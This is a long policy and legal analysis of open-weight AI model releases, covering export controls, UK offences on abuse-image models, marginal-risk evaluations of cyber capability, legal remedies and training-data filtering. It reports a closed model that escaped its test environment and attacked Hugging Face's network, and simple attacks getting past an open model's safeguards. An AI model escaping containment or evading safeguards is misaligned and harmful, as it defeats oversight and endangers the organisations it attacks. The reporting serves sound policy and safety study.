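Controls in one country can also make foreign open-weight models more attractive. The day after the US order against Anthropic's models in June, the Chinese company Z.AI released GLM-5.2 and advertised that any business could download and run it, according to an article in Lawfare. Z.AI must have prepared the release before the order, but the order gave it a selling point. An article in Just Security argues that although export controls can delay rivals in fields such as chipmaking equipment, they can no longer determine which country leads in AI.

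Some American officials have suggested restricting Chinese open-weight models. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* describes this as retaliation for alleged distillation, in which a company trains a model on the answers of a competitor's model. Such a restriction would punish a company for how it made its model, and would affect dangerous capabilities only by chance. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill, which Congress did not pass, to ban imports of Chinese AI technology, with prison sentences of up to 20 years. Critics pointed out that it could make downloading a DeepSeek model a crime.

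The US ban on Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, suggests what a ban on Chinese weights could do. In 2024 the Commerce Department forbade the company to sell its software or provide updates in the United States. It did not penalise existing customers, but antivirus software soon loses its value without updates. Because weights keep working indefinitely without them, a similar ban could persuade large companies and cloud providers to drop Chinese models, but anyone who had already downloaded one could still use it.

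*Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) proposes requiring safety tests for models from any country, which would address danger more directly than a ban based on nationality. But the United States can't make a company in Beijing wait for a test before it publishes a model. It could forbid American hosts and businesses from using models that haven't passed, which would give foreign developers that want those customers a reason to submit their models early.

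### Offences of possession and supply

British legislation now covers people who hold copies of models, as well as companies. Offenders fine-tune ordinary image generators on pictures of child sexual abuse, or on photographs of a particular child, and some sell the resulting models. According to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), one anonymous web page linked to models for generating images of 128 named victims. Making or possessing the images these models generate was already illegal in the UK, but the models were not.

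Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a "thing" made or adapted for creating such images. The definition includes electronic information, so it covers weights. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. A person who received the file without asking for it has a defence if they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. A person who neither knew nor had reason to suspect what the file was also has a defence. A hosting company is not guilty if it did not know what a user had stored and removes the file promptly once it learns.

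The Act received Royal Assent on April 29, 2026, but section 72 needs separate regulations to bring it into force. The government's online text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still marked section 72 as not in force in late August. The first regulations, on June 29, brought other parts of the Act into force, including provisions on tools that generate fake intimate images. The Home Office published police guidance on those tools in October. The law firm DWF expects further regulations to follow in stages, according to its guide, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026).

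Once section 72 applies, the police will be able to act against people unknown to the model's developer. Officers won't have to show that a suspect generated an image, or trace where the file came from. If they find such a model while searching a computer for something else, they can seize the computer and prosecute its owner. A recall leaves the choice to the holder, whereas the threat of prison may persuade some people to delete their copies before a search, though those who hide the files well will probably keep them.

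The offence depends on the purpose for which someone made or adapted a model. The factsheet says the offence will not criminalise AI developers whose models offenders misuse. Stable Diffusion 1.5 would therefore normally remain legal to possess, even though people have used it to make abuse images. A version fine-tuned to make them would be illegal. This protects ordinary users, but it also leaves base models in circulation that people can fine-tune into new illegal ones.

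A similar offence would be harder to write for models that can help with cyberattacks or weapons. A model built to produce abuse images has almost no lawful use outside police work and safety testing, so the public loses very little if it is banned. But security researchers need models that can find and exploit software flaws, and many people who use models without safeguards have harmless reasons for doing so. Legislators could limit an offence to models deliberately fine-tuned to design weapons. But if the original model could already give most of the same help, the law would ban the fine-tuned copy and leave a nearly equivalent model legal.

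## How much danger does a release add if it cannot be undone?

The danger a release adds is the extra harm people can do with the model, which is small if they can already get nearly the same help elsewhere. Tests in 2026 suggest that the best open-weight models now add considerable danger of cyberattacks, though defenders can reduce it by fixing software flaws. The evidence on biology is more limited, and the added danger there could last much longer.

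### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other sources already make possible. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They were responding to studies that showed that a model could produce something harmful, but not whether people could already get it elsewhere. For example, a model adds no marginal risk by repeating what Wikipedia says about a virus.

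Their framework has six steps. An analyst identifies the threat and who would carry it out, then describes the risk and the defences that exist without open models. The analyst next assesses the evidence that open models add to that risk and how easy it would be to defend against the added risk. Finally, the analyst states any assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to automated searches for software flaws. Attackers already had tools for this, while defenders could run the same tools first and pay outsiders to report flaws. The researchers knew of no evidence that attackers had successfully used open models for this purpose, and rated the marginal risk low. They reached the opposite conclusion about sexual images of real people made without consent. Photoshop users could already make these, but fine-tuned open models let unskilled people make them of a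 particular person, sometimes on a phone.

They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. Those six had not shown that open models made the danger worse, though their conclusions may still be right.

The low rating for software flaws depended on Kapoor and colleagues' stated assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Those assumptions look less safe now than they did in 2024.

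### Why permanence complicates the comparison

A developer can measure marginal risk only before or around the day of release, but copies of the weights may last for decades. Suppose H₁(t) is the expected harm in month t if the developer publishes the weights, and H₀(t) is the expected harm if it does not. A test on release day estimates H₁(0) − H₀(0), but the danger the release adds is the sum of H₁(t) − H₀(t) over all months from release onward.

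The added danger can be small even though the copies are permanent. If another company would have published an equally capable model three months later anyway, the first release mainly gives attackers three extra months. But the developer can't be sure of this in advance, and the other company may publish only because the first one did.

The choice of baseline also matters. Suppose twelve developers each publish a model slightly more useful to attackers than the one before. Each can truthfully say that its release added little danger, even though the twelve releases together added a lot. Because nobody can recall a published model, each release permanently raises the baseline for judging the next.

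An analyst can estimate how much danger a release adds by comparing it with a world in which the model is available only as a hosted service. Kapoor and colleagues allow this comparison, as long as the analyst checks how well the host's safeguards work. Zhang (2026) warns in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that results can mislead when analysts don't share a baseline, and that agreeing on one is often difficult.

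### How far open models trail closed ones

Closed models usually gain a dangerous ability before open-weight models do. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind in cyberattack ability (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). It estimated a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

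AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The easiest tasks suited someone like a data analyst, and the hardest suited a specialist with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which Z.AI published in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model almost seven months older.

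AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer network tests. The simulated networks also had no active defenders, so a model that succeeds there might fail against a well-guarded company. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, and thinks it may have slightly underestimated them.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar result. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 had cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and overall abilities similar to those of a closed model released six months before GLM-5.2.

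Open models can also be cheaper to run. AISI calculated that one long attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open model. An attacker who needs only one success can afford many more attempts at $1.19 each.

In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest gains in cyber ability that AISI had recorded. AISI said it could not predict from its estimate whether open models would match them.

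### Tests of GLM-5.3

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, and held back the weights for two weeks while security partners tested the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company at first gave access only to selected partners, in controlled environments.

A month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) of Anthropic compared the model with Mythos Preview in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected defenders because it could build complete attacks without human help. Vonk (2026) summarises the results in *Open weights, no brakes*. GLM-5.3 built a working attack on known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 56.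 In a second test, GLM-5.3 took full control of open-source programs in 4% of 100 tasks and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 had failed at all of them.

A difference of two tasks in a hundred is too small to show which model is better at the second test. But the results of both tests suggest that an open model nearly caught up with Mythos Preview in under five months. That is within AISI's range, even though Mythos Preview had been such a large advance.

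Fasano and colleagues also report that simulated attackers using simple methods got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts. The same methods all failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Anthropic competes with Z.AI and benefits if customers distrust open models, so outside evidence is useful. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular found GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, though still behind the leading models.

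None of these tests measures actual harm. On October 6, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Lambert took this as a reason to doubt calls for banning open models. The lack of publicly attributed attacks does count against predictions of immediate disaster. But victims often can't tell which model an attacker used, particularly if it ran on the attacker's own computer, and a careful attack can take longer than a month to prepare or discover.

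The low rating Kapoor and colleagues gave in 2024 therefore no longer fits the strongest open models. GLM-5.3 gives anyone with enough computing power an ability that Anthropic had restricted to selected defenders.

### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

A developer that releases weights also needs to know how dangerous an altered version could be. Before publishing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI's researchers tested what a capable adversary could turn it into.

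Zhang summarises a study of gpt-oss that included a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting in biology. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot scored about the same, and the best models came within five points of the researchers' estimate for human experts. According to Zhang, the study concluded that releasing gpt-oss could add new biological capabilities. OpenAI released the model anyway, so it presumably considered the addition acceptable.

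These scores show that the danger a release adds depends on the baseline. The release of gpt-oss added little to what an attacker could already do with other open models, but all these models together may have added much more compared with a world in which no open model came near an expert's score.

A model's score on a written test does not show that it can help someone build a working weapon. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from early 2024 which found that language models did not significantly improve people's access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet. They also suggest that information may not be the main obstacle. But those studies are old, and a web search is much less useful than an adviser who can work out why an experiment failed. By December 2025, AISI was reporting that models outperformed PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory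 work.

Good test results cannot rule out danger either. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that existing tests can show a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". This matters most for open weights, since a developer can't recall the model if the tests missed a danger.

### How the risk can rise

A model's weights stay the same after release, but people can learn to get more out of them. For example, Z.AI built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and said that "every gain comes from post-training", meaning training after the first and largest phase (quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3*, 2026). Two more months of work turned a model that failed all of Anthropic's harder tasks into one that nearly matched Mythos Preview.

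Z.AI did that work with its own staff, data and computers, and it may have had versions of the model that it never published. An outsider starting from GLM-5.2's public weights might have achieved much less. Even so, a tester who examined GLM-5.2 in June would have underestimated what further training could achieve. Training methods also tend to become cheaper and better known, so a small group may later be able to do work that only a developer can do this year.

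Better software around a model can have a similar effect without further training. A program that lets the model run code, check the results and try again can turn a model that gives good advice into a system that carries out a long attack by itself. Developers can test their models with the tools available at release, but not with tools written two years later.

### How the risk can fall

Fixing the flaws that a model can exploit makes the model less dangerous. If a browser maker fixes a flaw and users install the update, attacks on that flaw stop working, no matter how many copies of the model exist.

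Newer models can also make an old one irrelevant. GLM-5.2 was the strongest open model for cyberattacks in June 2026. CAISI found that Kimi K3, whose weights came out six weeks later, was better at building attacks. GLM-5.3 then overtook both. An attacker now has little reason to choose GLM-5.2, so removing every copy of it would barely reduce the danger of cyberattacks.

But the total danger has not fallen, because the attacker can use GLM-5.3 instead. An old model becomes harmless in this way only if defences have improved too. Attackers won't switch from an old open model to a newer closed one with good safeguards if the old one still helps them. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* suggests that developers could make a harmful model obsolete sooner by replacing it with a safer version. This would probably work for businesses that want a well-maintained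 model, but not for people who want the harmful ability.

### Software flaws and biology

Software makers can sometimes write a fix within days and send it to millions of machines at once, so the danger from a particular model could plausibly fall over time. But installing a fix often takes longer than writing it. The WannaCry attack of May 2017 disrupted British hospitals through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier. Some industrial equipment and cheap household devices never get updates, so an old model could remain dangerous to them as long as they stay connected.

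Defenders also have to protect everything, because an attacker needs only one way in. Zhang cites early polling in which experts leaned towards thinking that AI favours attackers in the short term. Defenders may do better in the long run, since they can use the same models to search their own code for flaws before they publish it.

Protecting people from a new virus takes longer than patching software. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and the first widely tested vaccine won approval about eleven months later, which was exceptionally fast. Companies that make DNA to order can refuse suspicious requests, and better ventilation or stocks of masks protect against many diseases at once. But these defences take years to build, and unlike a software fix, they do not make a model's knowledge obsolete, so an explanation of how to grow a virus will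 be as accurate in ten years as it is today.

The risk from biological knowledge in published weights is therefore more likely to rise than to fall, because better models and tools could help people use that knowledge while defences improve slowly. An attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, which limits the risk. But if a model provides enough help to overcome those obstacles, its developer can't count on other defences improving quickly to compensate.

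### The attack on Hugging Face

Open models can also help the people who respond to an attack. In July 2026 an autonomous AI system broke into Hugging Face's internal network, stole credentials and spread through several groups of servers over a weekend. The company's staff first tried to work out what it had done using leading hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open model, on the company's own machines.

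Hugging Face used the model to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions and reconstruct the attack in hours, work it said would usually take days. The stolen credentials in the records also never left the company's network. Hugging Face advises other organisations to have a capable model tested and ready before they need one. Its business depends on open models, but it says the incident is not an argument against safeguards on hosted ones.

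The attacker in the Hugging Face incident was a closed OpenAI model that had escaped from its test environment during a cybersecurity test, and no human directed the attack, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026). Anyone who assumed closed models were safe when analyzing marginal risk would have missed this.

Hosted services could offer some of the same help by approving security teams in advance. OpenAI and Anthropic already require organisations to register before using their best models for finding and exploiting flaws. But registration would not have kept Hugging Face's records on its own computers, and a company under attack has no time to apply.

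The incident is weaker support for publishing every new model. GLM-5.2 was good enough to reconstruct an attack even though it failed all of Anthropic's harder attack-building tasks. Defenders can apparently get substantial help from a model that is much less useful to attackers than the strongest ones.

### Using the lag to prepare

AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time. If a closed model gains a dangerous ability first, its developer can give defenders access to the model before the public. Defenders then have a few months to find and fix flaws before an open model can exploit them.

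Through Anthropic's Project Glasswing, selected defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues.

To tell whether anyone is safer, we would need to know how many of the 10,000 flaws had been fixed by late August, when GLM-5.3's weights came out, and on what share of affected machines the owners had installed the fixes. The number of flaws found does not show this. If a typical hospital takes eight months to install an update, a lag of four to seven months is too short, however quickly researchers find the flaws.

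Each time a developer publishes a strong open model, testers could also measure directly how well defenders have used the time since its closed predecessor appeared. The testers would run the model against the versions of important software in use on that day and against the current versions. If defenders had used the time well, the model would break into the older versions much more often.

For biology, evidence of preparation would include the share of DNA suppliers that screen their orders and how often they catch test orders placed by inspectors. Suppliers might be able to adopt better screening in a few months, but a country could not build vaccine factories or improve the air in its schools that quickly. Those projects would have to start well before any model made them urgent.

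## Do the three areas of law fail for the same reason?

Privacy, copyright and safety orders all lose their force for the same reason. A court or regulator can give orders only to people it can identify, and nobody can identify everyone who has a copy of released weights. How much this matters depends on the type of harm. Cutting off most users prevents most of the harm when it grows with the number of users, but if one determined person with one copy can do the damage, cutting off everyone else may achieve little. Money can also compensate for some of these harms but not others.

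### The three areas side by side

| Area of law | What it protects | Who can complain | Who owes the duty | What the law orders | What the order reaches after release | What can replace it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | People's control over information about them | The person concerned or a regulator | The developer and any other controller | Erasure, and reasonable steps to tell other controllers | Later versions, hosted services and companies known to hold copies | Filters on popular services; compensation |
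| Copyright | An author's exclusive right to copy a work | The copyright holder | Anyone who copies or distributes the work | An end to the copying, removal or destruction of copies, and payment | The developer, and platforms that receive a notice | Damages or a licence fee |
| Safety | The public | Mainly regulators | Mainly the developer | Tests before release; restriction, withdrawal or recall afterwards | The developer's own distribution, and hosts that cooperate | Better defences, such as software fixes |

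None of these orders reaches private copies. The British offence of possessing a model made to generate child abuse images will apply to private holders once it is in force, but the police will still have to find them.

The three areas also differ in how easy it is to identify what should be removed. A woman who wants her address removed can point to a line of text, and a novelist can point to a book. Copyright also covers output that is merely similar to the book, however, and US courts judge similarity by subjective tests. Dangerous knowledge may have no particular source. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a high school chemistry curriculum, from which someone could work out the formulas of toxic molecules. Removing all of that chemistry would remove far more than the dangerous knowledge, so a safety regulator may be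 unable to name anything to remove that is smaller than the whole model.

### Harm that grows with the number of copies

A novelist loses sales roughly in proportion to the number of people who get her book from a model instead of buying it. If takedowns stop 95% of that use, they prevent about 95% of the loss, and she has little reason to care about an engineer who keeps an old copy of the model.

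Much of the harm to privacy works the same way, and the courts have already accepted partial removal as a remedy. As Bogen and colleagues recount, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in 2019 that Google must hide certain search results from users in the EU, without necessarily deleting the underlying data. Google's measures had to at least "seriously discourage" people there from finding the links by searching for a name. Some safety harms also grow with use. The more teenagers can make fake sexual images of classmates, the more victims there are, so making the tools harder to find protects people even if some copies survive.

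Research on film piracy gives some idea of how well partial removal works. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) studied three rounds of court-ordered blocking in the UK. Internet providers blocked The Pirate Bay in 2012, 19 more sites in 2013 and another 53 in 2014. The orders removed no films from the internet. The researchers compared people who had used the blocked sites heavily with people who had used them little or not at all. After the first round, Pirate Bay users moved to other piracy sites. After each of the two larger rounds, piracy fell and the affected users visited paid streaming services 7% to 12% more.

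Danaher and colleagues found evidence that the larger rounds worked because people had to spend time finding and learning to use another site. If people who download models behave similarly, removing one from Hugging Face alone may do little, while removing it from several platforms at once could reduce its use considerably. Closing a single site can still help, though. *From Bootleg to Binge* followed 2,557 Brazilian internet users after police shut the country's most visited piracy site in 2015. Affected users made 20% more visits to other piracy streaming sites and 6% more visits to Netflix.

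The comparison with piracy applies best to ordinary users, who can switch to a lawful alternative. A film viewer can pay for Netflix, and a business can choose another model. A person who wants a model to help with an attack has no lawful alternative, so he will probably accept a longer search.

### Harm that needs only one copy

Suppose 1,000 people hold a model that could help cause a disaster, and each independently has a 1% chance of causing it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^1000, or about 99.996%. If takedowns leave only ten holders, the chance falls to 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%.

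Even on these assumptions, removing most of the copies is not enough. If 90% of the copies are removed, leaving 100 holders, the chance of disaster is still about 63%. The same removals would have prevented 90% of a novelist's lost sales.

The calculation also overstates the benefit of takedowns, because it assumes that people who give up their copies are as dangerous as those who keep them. Suppose instead that 990 of the 1,000 holders are harmless and the other ten are each certain to cause the disaster. The average chance per holder is still 1%, but the harmless holders are the most likely to delete the model when asked. If all 990 delete it and the other ten refuse, the chance of disaster remains 100%.

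The calculation also ignores people who don't have a copy yet and go looking for one. Suppose ten copies remain on file-sharing networks and little-known accounts, and a determined searcher has an independent 20% chance of finding each. His chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. Removing 99% of the copies has slowed him down but only slightly reduced his chance of success. Once he has the model, he can give it to others.

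The risk grows over time. If the 1% is each holder's chance per year, there is a 63% chance that at least one of ten holders will cause the disaster within ten years.

Tse and colleagues consider the risk from the largest open-weight models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors, so these models may have few dangerous holders. But an organisation that can pay for dozens of specialised chips can also afford a thorough search for a copy.

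### Can money repair the harm?

The distinction between property rules and liability rules helps explain what people lose when a release makes an order unenforceable. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) examines how the law should protect an entitlement, such as the right to keep one's land or to have quiet. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement must buy it from its holder at a price the holder accepts. Under a liability rule, someone may take or destroy it if they pay an amount set by a court or another public body. A homeowner can refuse to sell to a private buyer, but the government can take the house for a road if it pays compensation.

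A property rule protects an author who can get an injunction before release, because the developer must agree a price with her or leave her book out. After release, no court can restore her veto over copies that others already hold, so for those copies she has in practice only a liability rule, whatever the statute says. The same is true of a person whose address is in the weights.

Many authors may not lose much by this. Calabresi and Melamed argue that a liability rule can work better when reaching agreement with everyone would be too expensive. They imagine a town that wants to turn land with 1,000 owners into a park. The park is worth $10 million to the town and the land is worth $8 million to its owners, so a sale would benefit everyone. But if enough owners hold out for a larger share of the gain, the town never gets the park. A model trained on hundreds of thousands of books raises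 a similar problem. An author with the power to have the whole model destroyed could demand far more than a licence for her book would normally cost.

A price set by others can also be too low. Calabresi and Melamed point out that an owner may have a sentimental attachment to his land that the official value leaves out. This objection is strongest for privacy. Books have a market, so a court can estimate a licence fee, but no market sets a price for keeping a home address secret. Compensation may help someone who has suffered embarrassment or lost a job, but it can't restore the safety of someone whose attacker now knows where she lives.

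A dangerous capability can also hurt people who had no dealings with the developer or the person who downloaded the model. Calabresi and Melamed describe a stricter form of protection, inalienability, which forbids a transfer even between a willing buyer and seller. They think such a ban can be efficient if a sale would injure so many outsiders that no buyer would pay the full cost, or if nobody can put an acceptable price on the injury. A pandemic caused with a model's help would meet both conditions.

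Their example of such a ban stops a landowner from selling to a polluter, and they assume that avoiding the pollution clearly costs less than suffering it. That is seldom clear for a model, because a ban would also keep it from hospitals, researchers and security teams. The argument therefore supports a ban on releasing models likely to enable mass deaths, but not a ban on releasing every model that could do some hard-to-price harm.

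### When rules in advance work better than lawsuits

Even if money cannot repair a harm, the threat of having to pay might prevent it. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four considerations in choosing between lawsuits after an accident and safety rules set in advance: who knows more about the risk, whether the responsible party could pay for all the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

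Inability to pay weakens the threat of a lawsuit even against a rich company. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion plans a release that has a one in a thousand chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer can lose only the $10 billion it has, so its own expected loss is $10 million. If lawsuits were its only concern, it would spend at most $10 million to remove the risk, although society would benefit from it spending up to $1 billion. Copyright and privacy claims less often exceed what a developer can pay. Anthropic, for example, could afford its $1.5 billion settlement with authors.

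Compulsory insurance could help with this problem. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that if insurers are very effective at reducing certain harms, that is a reason to make AI developers more liable for them. An insurer could refuse to cover a release until the developer had tested the model. The insurer would have to set its conditions before release, because neither it nor the developer could supervise downloaded copies.

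A developer may also escape a lawsuit because nobody can trace the harm to its model. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) mentions this problem among the arguments for rules that apply before harm occurs, since AI harms can go unnoticed or be hard to measure. Releasing the weights makes tracing harder. A host can put hidden labels in a model's output, but Tse and colleagues note that users of downloaded weights can run the model without the labels or remove them. Researchers have tried putting an identifying pattern in the weights themselves, but making such patterns survive changes to the model is an open problem, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

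For copyright, release has nearly the opposite effect. An author can download the weights and measure how much of her book the model has memorised, which is harder with a closed model. She may therefore have better evidence against the developer than a cyberattack victim has against anyone.

The other two considerations partly favour lawsuits. A developer usually knows its model better than a regulator does, though a government may know more about the people who would misuse it. Lawsuits also cost nothing until someone is harmed, while requiring tests of every model on Hugging Face would be expensive, and the tests would mostly confirm that small models are harmless. Both points are reasons to limit strict advance rules to the few most capable models.

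*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects to relying on lawsuits because judges and juries with no particular expertise would set the first real standards. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) objects to relying only on prevention because even sophisticated assessments can't reliably anticipate harms that appear only in use. It describes proposals to shift the burden of proof from victims to developers, who would have to show that they were not at fault.

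In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), Shavell found that using liability and regulation together is generally better than using either alone. Regulators make mistakes because they know too little, and lawsuits deter too little because some defendants escape liability or can't pay. For open weights, the right mixture probably varies with the harm. Payment afterwards can be the main remedy for copying published books, but it is a poor substitute for precautions against a disaster that would bankrupt the developer and leave no evidence of which model contributed.

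### Harms that do not fit their area of law

The distinction between harms that require many copies and harms that require only one does not match the division between areas of law. If Claire, the teacher in Lyon, were hiding from a violent former partner, a single old copy would matter to her privacy claim. Mass fraud committed with a model is a safety problem, but the harm grows with use, so removing the model from the main platforms could prevent much of the damage.

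A regulator should therefore ask how the harm happens before deciding whether a takedown is worthwhile. If the person harmed is in hiding, it may be better to spend money on helping them move than on finding more copies of their old address.

Some dangerous capabilities also become less dangerous over time, which makes delay valuable. Suppose a takedown forces an attacker to search for three months before finding a model that can exploit a known software flaw. If most users install the fix in those months, the takedown will have prevented most of the attack's damage, even though copies of the model remain available. The same delay would achieve much less against biological weapons, where defences improve more slowly.

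### Are weights different from books and leaked files?

Long before AI, people published things that nobody could take back. A government that bans a book can't collect every copy, and a company whose emails leak can't make strangers forget or delete them. Some of the things published were also tools. The WannaCry attackers used a hacking method leaked from the US National Security Agency, and designs for 3D-printable guns have circulated online since 2013.

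A court still thought it worthwhile to limit further distribution of the gun designs after they had been public for five years. The State Department agreed in April 2018 to let the designs go online, and eight states and the District of Columbia sued, according to Duke Center for Firearms Law's *Litigation Highlight* (2019). That summer the judge blocked the change while the case continued, in *State of Washington et al v. United States Department of State* (Lasnik, 2018).

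Permanence is therefore not new, but people can do more with weights than with most earlier publications. Unlike a book, a model can answer follow-up questions and produce material that nobody wrote before. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that its holder can also combine it with other models or build it into a program that acts without supervision. People could also use the leaked hacking method to attack computers, but it exploited particular flaws in Windows and lost most of its usefulness as users installed the fix.

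A file of weights also combines far more material than a single leaked document. The same numbers may hold a woman's address, passages from a novel and dangerous knowledge, along with everything that makes the model useful. A publisher can reprint a book without the offending page, but destroying a model to remove an address also destroys the tool that a hospital uses to summarise records. Bogen and colleagues compare this with personal computers, because nobody can build one that does everything except what a law forbids. A judge therefore has more reason to refuse an order against a model than one against a leaked document.

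Finally, nobody can read a model's weights before release the way a publisher's lawyer can read a book before it goes to press. People may therefore discover years after the release, when the developer no longer exists and the copies still work, that the model has memorised their private letters.

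## Can a model be corrected before or after its weights are released?

A developer can do much more to correct a model before releasing its weights than afterwards. Before release, it can leave material out of the training data or try to remove what the model has already learned. After release, it can offer a corrected version, but nobody has to download it. The early measures work better against some harms than others. Leaving material out can keep a model from learning a private detail or a specialised branch of science, but may do little about hacking, because hacking overlaps heavily with ordinary programming and security work.

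### Removing duplicates and filtering the training data

Models are more likely to memorise text that is repeated in their training data, so the simplest precaution is to remove the duplicates. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in a widely used collection of web pages. Models they trained without the duplicates produced memorised text about a tenth as often.

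Removing duplicates helps with both personal data and copyrighted works, and nobody has to decide in advance which pages or books are sensitive. But the programs that find duplicates look for long matching passages, so they can miss a telephone number that appears on fifty otherwise different pages. Removing duplicates also does little about dangerous knowledge, because a model can learn the same fact from many differently worded explanations.

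Filtering removes material altogether. A program can easily recognise an email address, but not every sentence that reveals someone's illness. It can also be unclear how much to remove. Bogen and colleagues give the example of someone who asks a developer to delete their photographs from a training set. The developer has to decide whether this includes family photographs, or pictures of strangers with the person in the background.

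Even after perfect filtering, a model may still produce what the developer removed. The image generator CommonCanvas was trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, which permit reuse. It could still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse, because the pictures included photographs people had taken of the character. A model that has learned what telephone numbers look like may produce a real one that was not in its training data. If a user supplies a few details about a person, the model may also correctly guess that person's health from what it learned about similar people.

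Bogen and colleagues distinguish between removing data and suppressing outputs. Removal may be enough for someone who objects to a company using her data without consent. A film studio that wants a model to stop drawing its character needs suppression, but no program can reliably apply copyright law's test of similarity to the model's outputs.

### The Deep Ignorance study

Filtering the training text can also keep a model from learning a dangerous subject. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on all the text and removed documents related to biological weapons before training the others.

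Their full filter had two stages. A program first searched each document for terms on a blocklist, such as "pathogen", and kept any document with fewer than two of them. A small language model then screened the other documents and selected which to remove. This second stage spared many harmless biology texts and used less than 1% as much computing power as training. The strictest filter skipped the second stage and removed every document with two or more blocklisted terms, about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training.

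The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology relevant to weapons. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of these questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the models never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and they did as well as the unfiltered model on tests of unrelated knowledge.

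The researchers then measured tamper resistance, or how well a safeguard survives later changes to the weights. They fine-tuned the models on text about the missing subject, as anyone with the weights could do. The filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training. Earlier methods had generally failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on harmless text also quickly undid the safeguards added after training, but it did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

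This is probably because safeguards added later leave the knowledge in the weights, whereas a model trained on filtered data has to learn the subject for the first time.

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not much training. Those steps used 305 million tokens, about 0.06% of the text the models had already been trained on. The researchers expect that an attacker would find it harder to get good training data than to pay for computing power. The WMDP tests and datasets cost more than $200,000 to make and cover only fairly harmless knowledge related to dangerous topics.

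A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied the abstract of a scientific paper, the filtered models answered questions about it well. Circuit breaking, a kind of training that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, largely prevented this, but no combination of safeguards withstood every attack. They note that anyone who can find such a paper could read it without a model. That is less reassuring if the reader is a beginner who needs the model to explain the paper.

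The researchers also tried teaching models false biology. It did not improve on filtering, and often raised the models' scores on the test.

### Later studies of filtering

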